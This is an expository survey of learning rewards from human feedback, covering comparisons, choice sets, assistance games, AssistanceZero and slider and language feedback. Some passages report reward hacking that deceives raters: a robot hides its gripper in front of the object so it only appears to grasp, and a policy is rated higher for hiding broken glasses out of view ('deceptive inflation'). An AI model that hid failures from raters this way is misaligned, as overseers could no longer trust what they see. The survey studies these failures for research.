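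The bluntest intervention is to switch the machine off. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, the person could also have done nothing and let the robot carry on as planned. If they press the button at time t, the robot infers that stopping is probably better:

r(ξ_R up to t, then standing still) ≥ r(ξ_R).

Pressing a robot's stop button has the form of an ordinary comparison, but the person makes it unprompted, about something the robot was just about to do. The robot can also learn from the button not being pressed, but only if the person was paying attention and chose not to stop it.

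When people can intervene in several ways, their choice between them is evidence too. Jeon and colleagues call it a meta-choice. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it presumably saw no correction worth making. The model gives a kind of feedback Cᵢ the probability

P(Cᵢ | r) ∝ exp(β₀ · E[r(ξ)]),

where E[r(ξ)] is the average reward of the trajectories that the person would bring about with that kind of feedback. The coefficient β₀ describes how reliably they choose the most suitable kind.

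Jeon and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid with a goal and some lava. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava, so the person switched the robot off. A robot that considered the rejected corrections became more certain that lava was bad. In another layout, the person could have switched the robot off but corrected it instead because that was the better option, which showed that reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts, this robot learned more than a robot that used only the feedback it received, and its advantage grew with β₀.

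The extra inference can also mislead the robot. When the simulated person chose the kind of feedback at random and the robot assumed they had a reason, its beliefs went badly wrong and it lost a lot of reward. Real people may press the off button because it is within reach, or because pushing the robot's heavy arm is hard. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly.

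A rater reveals nothing by choosing how to give feedback. The 2017 contractors' only such choice was whether to refuse a comparison, and the system discarded the refusals.

### Why richer feedback is easier to misread

The case for comparisons is that all these inferences depend on guesses about the person. To interpret a demonstration, a machine must guess what else the person could have demonstrated. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the danger of guessing wrong with a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop has two packets, but the shopper notices only the one with flashier packaging, a higher price and fewer peanuts, and buys it. If the robot assumes that the shopper considered both, it concludes that they prefer all three features.

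Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in one set, while the robot assumed they had chosen from another. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the real options. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake they studied, so the robot often did just as well despite the error.

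The averages depended on whether the person could have given the best demonstration:

- If they could, and the robot knew it, the average loss was close to zero, even when the robot was wrong about other options.
- If they could not but the robot thought they could, the average loss was 0.23, provided that the robot's set included everything the person could really do.
- If the robot's set also left out some of the person's real options, the average loss was 2.06, and the worst case was 24.7.

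In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Suppose someone can demonstrate only two paths, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly less bad one. The robot wrongly assumes they chose it from a set in which every other path was shorter and had less lava, so it infers that they prefer long paths and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming many options, since a large set is more likely to include the ones the person really had.

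In most of these tests the researchers drew the sets at random, so the results are little evidence of how often people and robots disagree in practice. They also tested one plausible human bias by simulating a person who considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot assumed the person had also considered stopping short of the goal to avoid the lava, and this difference alone made it learn a very wrong reward.

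The machine must also guess what the person is trying to do. Milli and Dragan describe a robot that wants to know whether it may walk on the grass and already knows that it may use the pavement. Someone who is just going somewhere will use either if the grass is allowed. Someone who is teaching will walk on the grass to make the point. Now suppose that the person walks on the pavement, and that the robot started out undecided. If it assumes that they are just walking, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to

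1 / (1 + ½) = ⅔.

If the AI assumes that the person is teaching, it concludes that grass is certainly forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed. This is a bad mistake if the person was just on their way to work.

Milli and Dragan prove that it is safer to assume that people are just doing the task. Let U(person, robot) be the payoff that the two share, where a "literal" person simply does the task and a "literal" robot assumes this, while a "teaching" robot assumes that the person is teaching. Then

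U(teaching, teaching) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teaching).

The left inequality holds because the teaching robot is the best partner for a teaching person. The middle one holds because a teacher adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person, who ignores the robot. The right one holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So of the two mismatched pairs, a teacher with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person whose robot assumes they are teaching.

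The data from the 60 people favoured the literal robot even more strongly. It guessed the reward most accurately when people were trying to teach. Even then it did slightly better than the teaching robot, which was designed for such people, though that difference was not significant. One reason the teaching robot fell short is that people don't all teach the same way. The model of a teacher described only 70% of them better than the model of someone just doing the task did. In simulation, that much variety cut the teaching robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. But this explains only part of the shortfall, and giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves better did not help.

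These results are reassuring for a designer who wants to allow demonstrations. Teaching helps even when the robot takes it literally, both in the 2016 simulation and with real people, so the robot may not need a sophisticated theory of its teacher. However, the people in the experiment thought they were teaching another person, and they might have taught a machine differently.

Demonstrations can also differ from what the person wants the machine to do. The people who walked in loops over safe tiles were showing the learner that the tiles were safe, and presumably did not want it to waste time on loops. The difference can be unintentional too. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang et al., 2017) found that people preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. A car that learned from their driving would have driven less defensively than they wanted, while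 asking them to compare two rides could have revealed their preference.

Some demonstrations are poor. The tester in Ibarz and colleagues' study never used the best strategy in Breakout, which is to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball behind it. When the system automatically ranked the tester's clips above the machine's, the machine played worse.

With a comparison, the options are at least known exactly, because they are the two clips on the screen. The machine can learn from the choice without assumptions about what else the person could have done, how well they can steer a robot or why they intervened when they did. That removes a class of mistakes, including the worst ones that Freedman and colleagues found.

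The system still has to infer what the rater noticed and what they meant by their answer. A rater can overlook something in a clip. Raters may also answer in a way meant to teach the machine. Ibarz and colleagues told their raters to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference from their answers, so it sometimes rewarded the machine for dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

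## What is lost when the person stays outside the environment?

A rater who compares clips sees only a video of the environment, which limits how accurate their judgements can be. The rater also answers after the machine has finished acting, so the machine cannot ask them a question halfway through a task or watch what they do next.

### Judging a picture of the world

The raters in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments could not see torque. On a real robot, large torques use energy and wear out the motors. If two clips show the same backflip but one took twice the torque, a rater rates them equal, and the reward model learns that torque doesn't matter. A designer could add a torque gauge to the screen, but would first have to realise that torque matters.

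A clip also leaves out what happened before and after it, which probably contributed to the failure with human raters in Qbert. In the Atari games, raters often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context. The two clips in a pair usually start from different situations, since the method does not assume that anyone can reset the environment to a chosen state. One Hopper may be landing neatly while the other is recovering from a stumble, and the rater has to decide whether to judge the result or how well each robot coped. The 2017 method worked despite this.

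OpenAI's blog post about the work describes a more serious problem. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Depth is hard to judge from a single camera view, but someone standing next to a real robot could have seen the gap by moving their head. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

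The trick could have arisen without anyone intending it. If a few early clips happened to show the gripper in front of the object and raters preferred them, the reward model would score that position highly and training would push the policy towards it.

### When hiding a failure earns a better rating

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens in general when raters see only part of what the machine does. Let G(ξ) be the true total reward of a trajectory ξ, and O(ξ) what the rater sees of it. The rater considers which trajectories ξ′ could have produced this view, gives each a probability B, and judges the average:

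G_obs(ξ) = Σ B(ξ′ | O(ξ)) · G(ξ′).

If the reward model is trained as if the rater saw everything, it fits G_obs instead of G. The policy then learns to maximise the return that the rater believes it achieved.

Suppose a robot has to clear glasses from a table. A clear table is worth 10 points, a broken glass subtracts 20, and each extra minute subtracts 1. The camera shows the near side of the table but not the floor on the far side. When raters can't see the floor, they suspect a breakage 10% of the time.

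| What the robot does | True value on average | Rater's estimate on average |
|---|---|---|
| Works slowly on the near side, takes 4 extra minutes, breaks nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Works fast on the near side, breaks a glass half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Works fast on the far side, breaks a glass half the time | 0 | 8 |

The last estimate is 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, that a rater prefers the work with hidden breakages to the careful work. More comparisons would only fit the reward model more closely to this wrong ranking. Raters would usually prefer the careful robot if they put the chance of an unseen breakage above 20%.

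A policy's average rating J_obs differs from its true average reward J by the rater's mistakes:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. Half the time, the fast robot on the far side breaks a glass and is worth −10, and the rater overestimates it by 18, so E⁺ = 9. The other half of the time, it is worth 10 and the rater underestimates it by 2, so E⁻ = 1. Its true average value is 0, so the rating is 0 + 9 − 1 = 8.

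If the highest-rated policy is worse than the best possible policy, it must make up the difference through the rater's mistakes, with either a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the machine gives up real value to make its good work visible. For example, a careful robot might save a minute by working on the far side, which raises its true value to 7. But raters would suspect a breakage and rate it only 5, so between these two options training favours the near side, where the robot's true value and rating are both 6.

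The theory treats the rater's beliefs as fixed. Real raters may grow suspicious of a robot that always works out of sight, or may never think about the floor. Designers who know what raters can't see can allow for it. Lang and colleagues show that this is sometimes enough to recover the true reward, but that in other cases no number of comparisons can determine it. In the example, the machine can learn how much raters mind breakages from those on the near side. If the camera never showed where glasses land, raters would suspect a breakage equally in every clip. That suspicion would cancel out of every comparison, and the machine could not learn how much they mind a broken glass.

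### When every clip looks good

Raters can also struggle when they can see everything relevant but the differences between clips become small. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. It learned either from people's comparisons or from those of a simulated rater that followed the official reward. Both conditions used 1,000 comparisons in ten rounds, with the last round after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps. For the human comparisons, fifty people judged each pair, and the majority's choice was used as the label.

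The researchers divided each policy's score by the score of a policy trained on the official reward, so 1 means equally good:

| Stage of training | Rater | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of comparisons | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

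Human raters and the simulated rater were about equally useful until the comparisons stopped. After that, the policies trained by the simulated rater did better, especially at standing. In a separate test, both kinds of rater judged the same early clips, in which the walker moved almost at random. The policies trained on people's answers did better on all three tasks, with 0.87 against 0.69 for walking.

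Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide the machine once its behaviour resembles the target. That seems plausible. Almost anyone can tell whether a walker is on its feet or on its back, but two good postures may differ by a few centimetres. A program measures that difference exactly, while a person has to estimate it from a video.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the last two rounds, people agreed less with the simulated rater on the walking task, as one would expect, but slightly more on the other two tasks. Training only on pairs that people largely agreed on did not help much, so random disagreement was probably not the main problem. The measure also favours the simulated rater, which chose clips by the same official reward that the researchers used to score the policies. If people preferred a different way of standing, their policy would lose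 points for it. On the other hand, the policy that people had taught to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at times, which nobody had asked for.

Long tasks are also hard to judge by comparison. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained their building assistant for Minecraft, they considered having people compare single actions taken in the same situation, as raters usually do with a chatbot's replies. But more than half of the assistant's actions are usually movements, and nobody can say whether a step to the left is better than a step up without knowing what it leads to. Raters could compare whole building sessions instead, but people took about 20 minutes to build most of a house, so a rater would have to watch 40 minutes of play at normal speed to make one comparison.

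### Learning first, or learning while acting

Keeping the person outside the environment also limits how they and the machine can interact. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two ways of using human feedback. In reward learning, the person gives feedback from outside the environment. The machine uses that feedback to estimate a reward function, then looks for the policy that does best on the estimate. In assistance, the person is part of the environment, and their goal is a feature of it that the machine can't observe directly. A single policy has to both learn about the goal and act on it, in any order.

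An assistant's policy has the form πᴿ(aᴿ | h), where the history h contains everything the person and the assistant have done so far. The assistant never settles on a final reward function. Whenever the person acts, the assistant can update its beliefs about the goal θ and change its next action. Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is the special case of assistance in which the person only answers questions and the machine gets all the answers before it starts to act.

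The 2017 method does not quite fit this description, because raters keep answering while the policy trains. But the policy treats the current scores as final. It never acts to get an answer or holds off on an action because an answer is coming. The answers stop when training ends. CHAI (2020), a research centre at Berkeley that has developed much of the theory of assistance, lists the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running as a key feature of its approach.

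Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that bakes a pie. The robot doesn't know whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and the person is too busy to say. Every pie needs dough, so the robot can make the dough now and leave the filling until the person is free.

In an invented example, the right pie is worth 9 points, a wrong one 0, and each minute of delay subtracts 0.2. The person will be free in ten minutes, which is how long the dough takes. A robot that guesses the filling gets 3 points on average. One that waits for an answer before starting gets 7, and one that starts with the dough gets 9. A robot that expects no further answers would have no reason to leave the filling until last.

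An assistant can also put off a question until it becomes relevant. If the robot finds worms in the apples, it can ask then whether the person wants the bad ones in the bin or on the compost. A robot that has to ask everything beforehand must either ask about worms before every apple pie or risk putting the bad apples in the wrong place. If there are 100 such complications and each has a 2% chance of coming up, asking in advance takes 100 questions, while asking when necessary takes two on average.

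A person can give a machine well-timed answers just by comparing options. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had a working robot ask an expert to choose between two actions. Their method chooses what to ask, and when, based on the expected value of the answer. But the expert has to be available while the robot is running, and so gives up much of the freedom that makes remote rating cheap.

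### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot sometimes has to help a person without having time to ask what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues give the example of a person approaching four doors while a robot tries to work out which one to open. Opening only door B doesn't help if that guess is wrong, so the robot does better to open both B and C. Door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C, so opening those would add nothing. Opening B and C increases the person's empowerment, a measure of how much they can influence what happens. A rater who compared clips afterwards could reward the robot for opening the right door, but the robot would still have to act for the next person without knowing where they were going.

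An assistant can also learn from what a person would have done anyway. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft sessions, the person dug the outline of a house's foundation, and the assistant dug out the rest. In another, the person started on a roof, and the assistant worked out its shape and finished it while the person built something else. The person did not have to stop building to teach the assistant, whereas a rater spends time on answers that have no other use.

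### An assistant that builds houses

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier studies used simple tasks, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, with fewer than 20 possible goals, while their own Minecraft game has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

The person and the assistant share a space of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The person can see a transparent blueprint of a house, but the assistant can't. The payoff is how much an action reduces the number of blocks that still have to be placed or broken to match the blueprint. A correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one usually loses 1, whoever takes it.

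Singling out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely goals would take 1,329 bits, or at least 1,860 comparisons if 5% of the answers are wrong. Identifying a real house would take far fewer because houses have walls, roofs and repeated patterns. But the house changes with every session, so a reward model trained on comparisons beforehand could learn what people generally like in a house, though not which house this person is building today.

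The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simulated person, but the resulting assistant contributed nothing. The payoff also depends on what the person does, and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong, so early in training the assistant learned most clearly that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points. PPO did a little better when the researchers changed the training, partly by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but it still built just 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks itself. The shared payoff of the assistance game removes that incentive.

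AssistanceZero, the method that worked, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by exploring possible future moves. Its neural network has four outputs:

- which actions look promising for the assistant
- how much payoff to expect from here on
- how likely each kind of block is at each location in the finished house
- what the person will probably do next

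To evaluate an action, the program simulates the person's likely response and estimates the payoff as

R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ p̂(θ | h′) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where the sum runs over all possible goals θ, and h′ is the history including the latest actions. Suppose a location is empty and the network gives an 80% chance that it should hold stone and a 20% chance that it should stay empty. Placing stone is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. If the chance of stone is only 40%, placing it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere. Its caution comes directly from its uncertainty about what the person wants.

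Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that imitated a human expert. Each worked with a simulated person on 1,000 or so houses that had not appeared in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
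| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then tested the assistants. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times in varying order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Nobody knew which assistant they had. The average helpfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 1.7 for the imitating assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed that AssistanceZero broke several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

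This is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal by working alongside someone. It does not show that assistance beats learning from preferences, because the researchers did not train an assistant on comparisons. The imitating assistant was also a weak baseline, since it had only nine sessions with a human expert to imitate.

The game also avoided a problem that preference learning was invented to solve, because the researchers could write down a payoff for every possible house by counting the blocks that were still wrong. No one has a list of every possible backflip with a payoff formula for each. In an assistance game, only the person knows θ, but the designers still need to know its possible values and what each would reward.

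The explicit payoff has an advantage over ratings because the simulation calculated it from the real blueprint during training, so the assistant gained nothing by making a bad wall look good. Similarly, a robot trained with an accurate penalty for broken glasses would gain nothing by dropping them out of sight. But somebody has to supply that accurate penalty, and even a person in the room can overlook a broken glass, although, unlike a rater, they can walk around the table and check.

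### What an assistant has to assume about people

To train an assistant, designers need a model of how a person will react to it. With a real person in the game, AssistanceZero's training would have taken more than 1,800 hours of building, because its roughly 8 million steps amount to as many as 5,500 full-length sessions of 20 minutes each. The simulated person replaces a real person's behaviour, much as the reward model in preference learning replaces their judgement.

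Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people, probably about six hours in total, and built and tested eight models of human players. Two models chose actions only to maximize payoff. They had finished at least 96% of a house after five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and they predicted people's next actions poorly. Assistants trained with these two models did worst when paired with the other models. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted people's actions best but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that plans ahead but is weighted toward actions to which the imitation model assigns high probability. It had finished 44% of the house after five minutes.

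The human time needed is therefore modest, close to the five hours of rating for an Atari game. But these people were following a blueprint from the researchers. In ordinary life, people may not know what they want until they try it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options whose value the person has yet to discover. A robot that ignored that the person was still learning was worse than no robot in almost every case. For example, someone who tries durian for the first time may only be finding out whether they like it, but a robot that took this for a settled preference might keep buying more.

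Raters can also be unsure what they want or change their minds, but their choices between two clips are still easier to model than everything a person might do while acting alongside an assistant.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slight mistake in modelling the person's reward can lead an assistant to do direct harm. It proposes that the assistant instead increase the person's empowerment, as in the example with the doors, which requires no model of their reward. This is attractive when many goals call for the same help. It is less clear how well it works for a specific goal, since an assistant needs some idea of what the roof should look like before it can build it.

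### The price of uncertainty

Computation has been another obstacle. When the person follows a fixed strategy, finding the best assistant amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Here, the hidden part is the person's goal. Exact solutions quickly become unmanageable because the machine has to plan for every belief it might form about that goal.

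The problem gets harder if the person is uncertain too, because the machine then needs beliefs about the person's beliefs. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the 2019 study, its first author recalls running a standard POMDP solver for hours just to check the answers for some very small environments. The project moved to training neural networks by reinforcement learning, which finds good strategies without listing beliefs explicitly.

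The retrospective notes that by 2022 the standard method was to train a reward model on preferences and then train a policy on the reward model, with no person acting in the environment. It concludes that assistance games were "just too hard to directly apply to large models and complicated settings" and were not very fruitful as theory either.

AssistanceZero weakens the objection about complicated settings. It handled 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and its search could run in real time on an ordinary gaming graphics card. But it relied on a simulator that ran about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and on a goal that the network could predict one location at a time, and few everyday tasks have either.

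Such training might also fail to produce the assistant that the theory describes, which keeps track of what the person might want and defers to them when unsure. Deep learning only selects a network that does well in the training games. A network might do well without reasoning this way, then behave differently in a situation the games did not cover. AssistanceZero partly reduces this worry because it has to predict the goal explicitly and use that prediction to plan. But the assistant did equally well when the researchers turned off planning after training and let the network choose actions directly. In that mode, its predictions about the house no longer feed into a calculation that anyone can inspect.

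### Agreeing on a code

Two players who want the same thing can still fail to coordinate. Suppose a person can press one of two buttons, and a robot responds by bringing tea, coffee or water. If the person presses the left button for tea and the robot takes it to mean coffee, both lose. After a mistake, they may both change what they take the button to mean and misunderstand each other again. Two buttons also can't distinguish three drinks, so the person and robot have to find the code that serves the person best overall.

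*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first guarantees that two players can learn such a code efficiently. The game lasts T rounds. In each round t, the person has a goal θₜ and takes an action that the assistant can see. The assistant responds, and both receive the same payoff r. A policy for the person, πᴴ, assigns an action to each goal, and a policy for the assistant, πᴬ, assigns a response to each of the person's actions. The paper measures success by the α-assistance regret:

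α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πᴴₜ, πᴬₜ; θₜ).

The first sum is the payoff of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, and the second is the payoff the players actually got. The factor α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the best payoff that counts as good enough.

A search through all pairs of policies would take too long. With 10 goals, five actions for the person and five responses, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. The paper gets around this by treating the assistant's policy as a menu S. Each entry pairs one action of the person with one response, and a person with the goal θ picks the best entry:

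V_θ(S) = max r(aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) over all pairs (aᴴ, aᴬ) in S.

Adding a choice to a menu never makes things worse, but it tends to help less as the menu grows. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and fast methods for such problems reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

To solve the coordination problem, the person changes plans rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. The person works out a plan for both players and follows their own half of it. The assistant learns by trial and error which response to give to each action, and adjusts its responses after every change of plan. The paper proves that the total regret is at most the regret of the joint plan plus the regret added while the assistant learns its responses, apart from a small term for the chance that the plan changes unusually often.

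With α = 1 − 1/e, the regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round then shrinks like T^(−1/4), so the players need 16 times as many rounds to halve it. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a change of plan, the rate improves to T^(−1/2), and halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds. No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% unless RP and NP, two classes of problems, are the same, which computer scientists widely assume is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and many actual games may allow much better results.

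These guarantees have little bearing on ordinary users. They require the person to run an algorithm that plans for both sides, but Leike and colleagues had objected in 2018 that designers cannot prescribe how users behave. The assistant must also see the payoff after each round, whereas in the original assistance game only the person sees it. In practice, someone would have to report the payoff, which amounts to scoring every response.

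The goals may change from round to round, but their order has to be fixed before the game begins. The paper proves fundamental limits on what the players can learn if later goals can depend on earlier rounds, which could easily happen if people's wishes change in response to the help they get. Each round is also separate, with one action and one response. Building a house takes hundreds of actions towards one goal, and the paper leaves such long interactions to future work.

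Finally, the running time grows with the number of possible goals. This growth is moderate by the standards of the theory, but it makes the running time far too long for a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. AssistanceZero handles that many by predicting each location of the house separately, a shortcut that the 2026 guarantees do not cover.

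## Can a remote rater give more information per answer?

Raters can keep watching recordings remotely but say more than which clip is better, which is a smaller change than bringing them into the environment. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and finds many kinds of feedback. It also notes that people benefit from expressive feedback, but the machine needs feedback it can learn from. Each new kind of answer therefore needs its own rule linking it to reward.

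### Saying how much better

A choice between two clips doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice with a slider. Its position ψ runs from −1, a strong preference for path Q, through 0 to 1, a strong preference for path P. A person who never errs would set it to

ψ = [r(P) − r(Q)] / c,

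where c is the difference in reward at which that person pushes the slider all the way. For bigger differences, ψ stays at 1 or −1.

Suppose a robot carries a drink past a hot pan. Each second it saves is worth 1 point, and each centimetre of distance from the pan is worth w points. Path P is 4 seconds faster, and path Q stays 10 centimetres further from the pan. If the rater picks P, the robot learns that 4 − 10w is positive, so w is below 0.4. If the rater instead moves the slider halfway towards P, the robot learns that 4 − 10w = 0.5c, where c is the difference in points that would move the slider all the way. To find c, the robot asks about another pair, in which one path is 2 seconds faster and the other stays 15 centimetres further from the pan. The rater moves the slider a quarter of the way towards the safer path, so 2 − 15w = −0.25c. The two equations give w = 0.2 and c = 4. Two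 plain choices would only have placed w between 0.13 and 0.4.

Wilde and colleagues prove that, for the same pairs and error-free answers, the slider never leaves a larger worst-case error than the choice, because a slider position also shows which path the person prefers. Real people are less exact, so the method assumes random error in the position and rounds it to the slider's step size. A slider with steps of 0.1 has 21 positions and could carry 4.4 bits. If a rater can only reproduce a position to within about a fifth of the scale, the maximum is closer to 2.3 bits. The researchers tested the slider in a driving simulation and in two user studies with a robot that serves drinks, and report significantly better learning than with choices.

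When many people rate, a slider loses some of the protection that comparisons offer, because a rater who likes extreme positions looks like one with strong preferences. Wilde and colleagues' robot handles this by estimating each user's scale along with the reward. That works for one user who gives many answers, but less well for a crowd of contractors who each give a few.

A rater who marks one clip at a time doesn't have to watch a second one for comparison. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) models a five-point mark with four cut-offs. A clip gets a 3 if its total reward, plus some random error in the rater's judgement, falls between the second and third cut-offs. The cut-offs need not be evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 can mean more or less than the step from 4 to 5. A system could fit separate cut-offs for each rater, which would account for generous raters but not for raters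 whose standards drift during the day.

### Pointing at what mattered

If raters could mark the moment when things went wrong, the machine would not have to do much of the work of finding it. One proposal is reward sketching, in which people continuously indicate the robot's progress as the recording plays. Wilde and colleagues object that this requires people to score separate parts of a trajectory, while moving a slider between two clips keeps the ease of comparing them.

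A stop button is simpler. Baur and colleagues model a supervisor who ends an attempt once it has become too bad. The chance of a stop at step τ, if none has come earlier, is

h = 1 − exp(−λ Σₜ ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ),

where the sum runs over the steps up to τ. Δₜ is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one available, λ is how strict the person is, and ρ is how much of an old mistake still counts one step later. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, a mistake that costs 2 points leads to an immediate stop with a probability of 0.86. If it doesn't, and the machine makes no further mistake, the chance at the next step is only 0.18. A stop is therefore strong evidence against the action just before it.

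This formula was written for supervisors, but it would also work for a rater who presses a button while watching a video. A clip of 32 steps then has 33 possible answers, including no press, so each answer gives at most about 5 bits. The rater could rewind to mark the exact frame, which would remove the reaction delay that complicates live training. But the rater has to recognise a mistake when it happens, which is easy when a robot steps into lava and hard when Hopper pushes off at a slightly wrong angle.

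Raters could also name the feature that decided their choice. If a rater prefers one of two robot paths past a laptop and a cup, adding "because of the laptop" shows which object mattered, which might otherwise take several more comparisons to learn. With four candidate features, the name can add up to 2 bits to the 1 bit from the choice. In 2018, Basu, Singhal and Dragan proposed adding such feature queries to comparisons. The 2017 method needed no list of features, but feature queries require somebody to design the features by hand, a drawback that Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*.

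### "Move higher"

Yang and colleagues let people respond to a single movement with a short phrase, such as "move farther from the stove". The system must first learn what such phrases mean, so the researchers collect pairs of trajectories, A and B, each with a phrase describing how B differs from A. One network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ, another turns a phrase into a list v, and training makes v point in the same direction as φ_B − φ_A.

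When a person then watches a movement and types a phrase, the system adds v to the movement's φ. The result stands for an imaginary movement that follows the advice. The reward model learns two things from it:

- The imaginary movement is better than the one the person saw.
- It is also better than the imaginary movements that other phrases would have produced, since the person could have asked for any of those.

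The phrase is in effect a choice from a large set of options, although the person watched only one clip. It also gives the rater back some initiative, because they could ask for an upright landing straight away.

Ten people tested this with a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a hook while keeping away from a pan. Each person gave 20 phrases and 20 comparisons about randomly chosen movements, and half the people started with each method. After every five answers, they rated the movement that the learned reward ranked highest. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher with phrases. In a survey afterwards, the phrase method scored 23.9% higher on average. Phrases also took 11.3% less time than comparisons, including typing, so a person could give about 13% more of them per minute. Nine people were satisfied with the time efficiency of phrases, compared with one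 for comparisons. However, eight people found comparisons convenient, while six found phrases convenient.

That is a good result for a small study, but it required preparing 321 recorded robot movements and nearly 500 sentences, and the system understands advice only about objects that appeared in this material. Although the rater needs no skill, the designers need a robot and a collection of descriptions before the first rater can start. Choosing the movements more cleverly might also have changed the gap, since active querying can make comparisons much more informative.

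An even shorter vocabulary can be enough. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used three answers: turn the action clockwise, turn it counterclockwise, or leave it as it is. A network learns to predict these corrections and then adjusts the machine's actions without the person. The researchers tested it on simulated billiards, where the machine chooses the direction of each shot, and on a four-legged robot walking to a goal. A program supplied the answers in place of a person.

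Directions needed a fifth as many answers as "good" or "bad" labels in billiards, and almost a tenth as many in navigation. The difference in information per answer helps explain the billiards result. A shot counted as good if it was within 5 degrees of the right one, as 1 in 36 random shots would be. The label for a random shot is therefore usually "bad" and carries only 0.18 bits, whereas clockwise and counterclockwise are about equally likely, so a direction carries about 1 bit. In navigation, where the margin was 20 degrees, the same calculation predicts only a twofold saving, so information per answer can't be the full explanation.

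The machine in these tests still learned from an official reward, such as a point for each pocketed ball, and the directions only guided its exploration, so the tests don't show that directions can replace a reward model. Directions also worked better for small adjustments than for large ones. After the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, 500 answers raised its success rate from 72% to 82%. In a very different environment, success fell from 68% to 65%, or to 61% when the system allowed bigger corrections.

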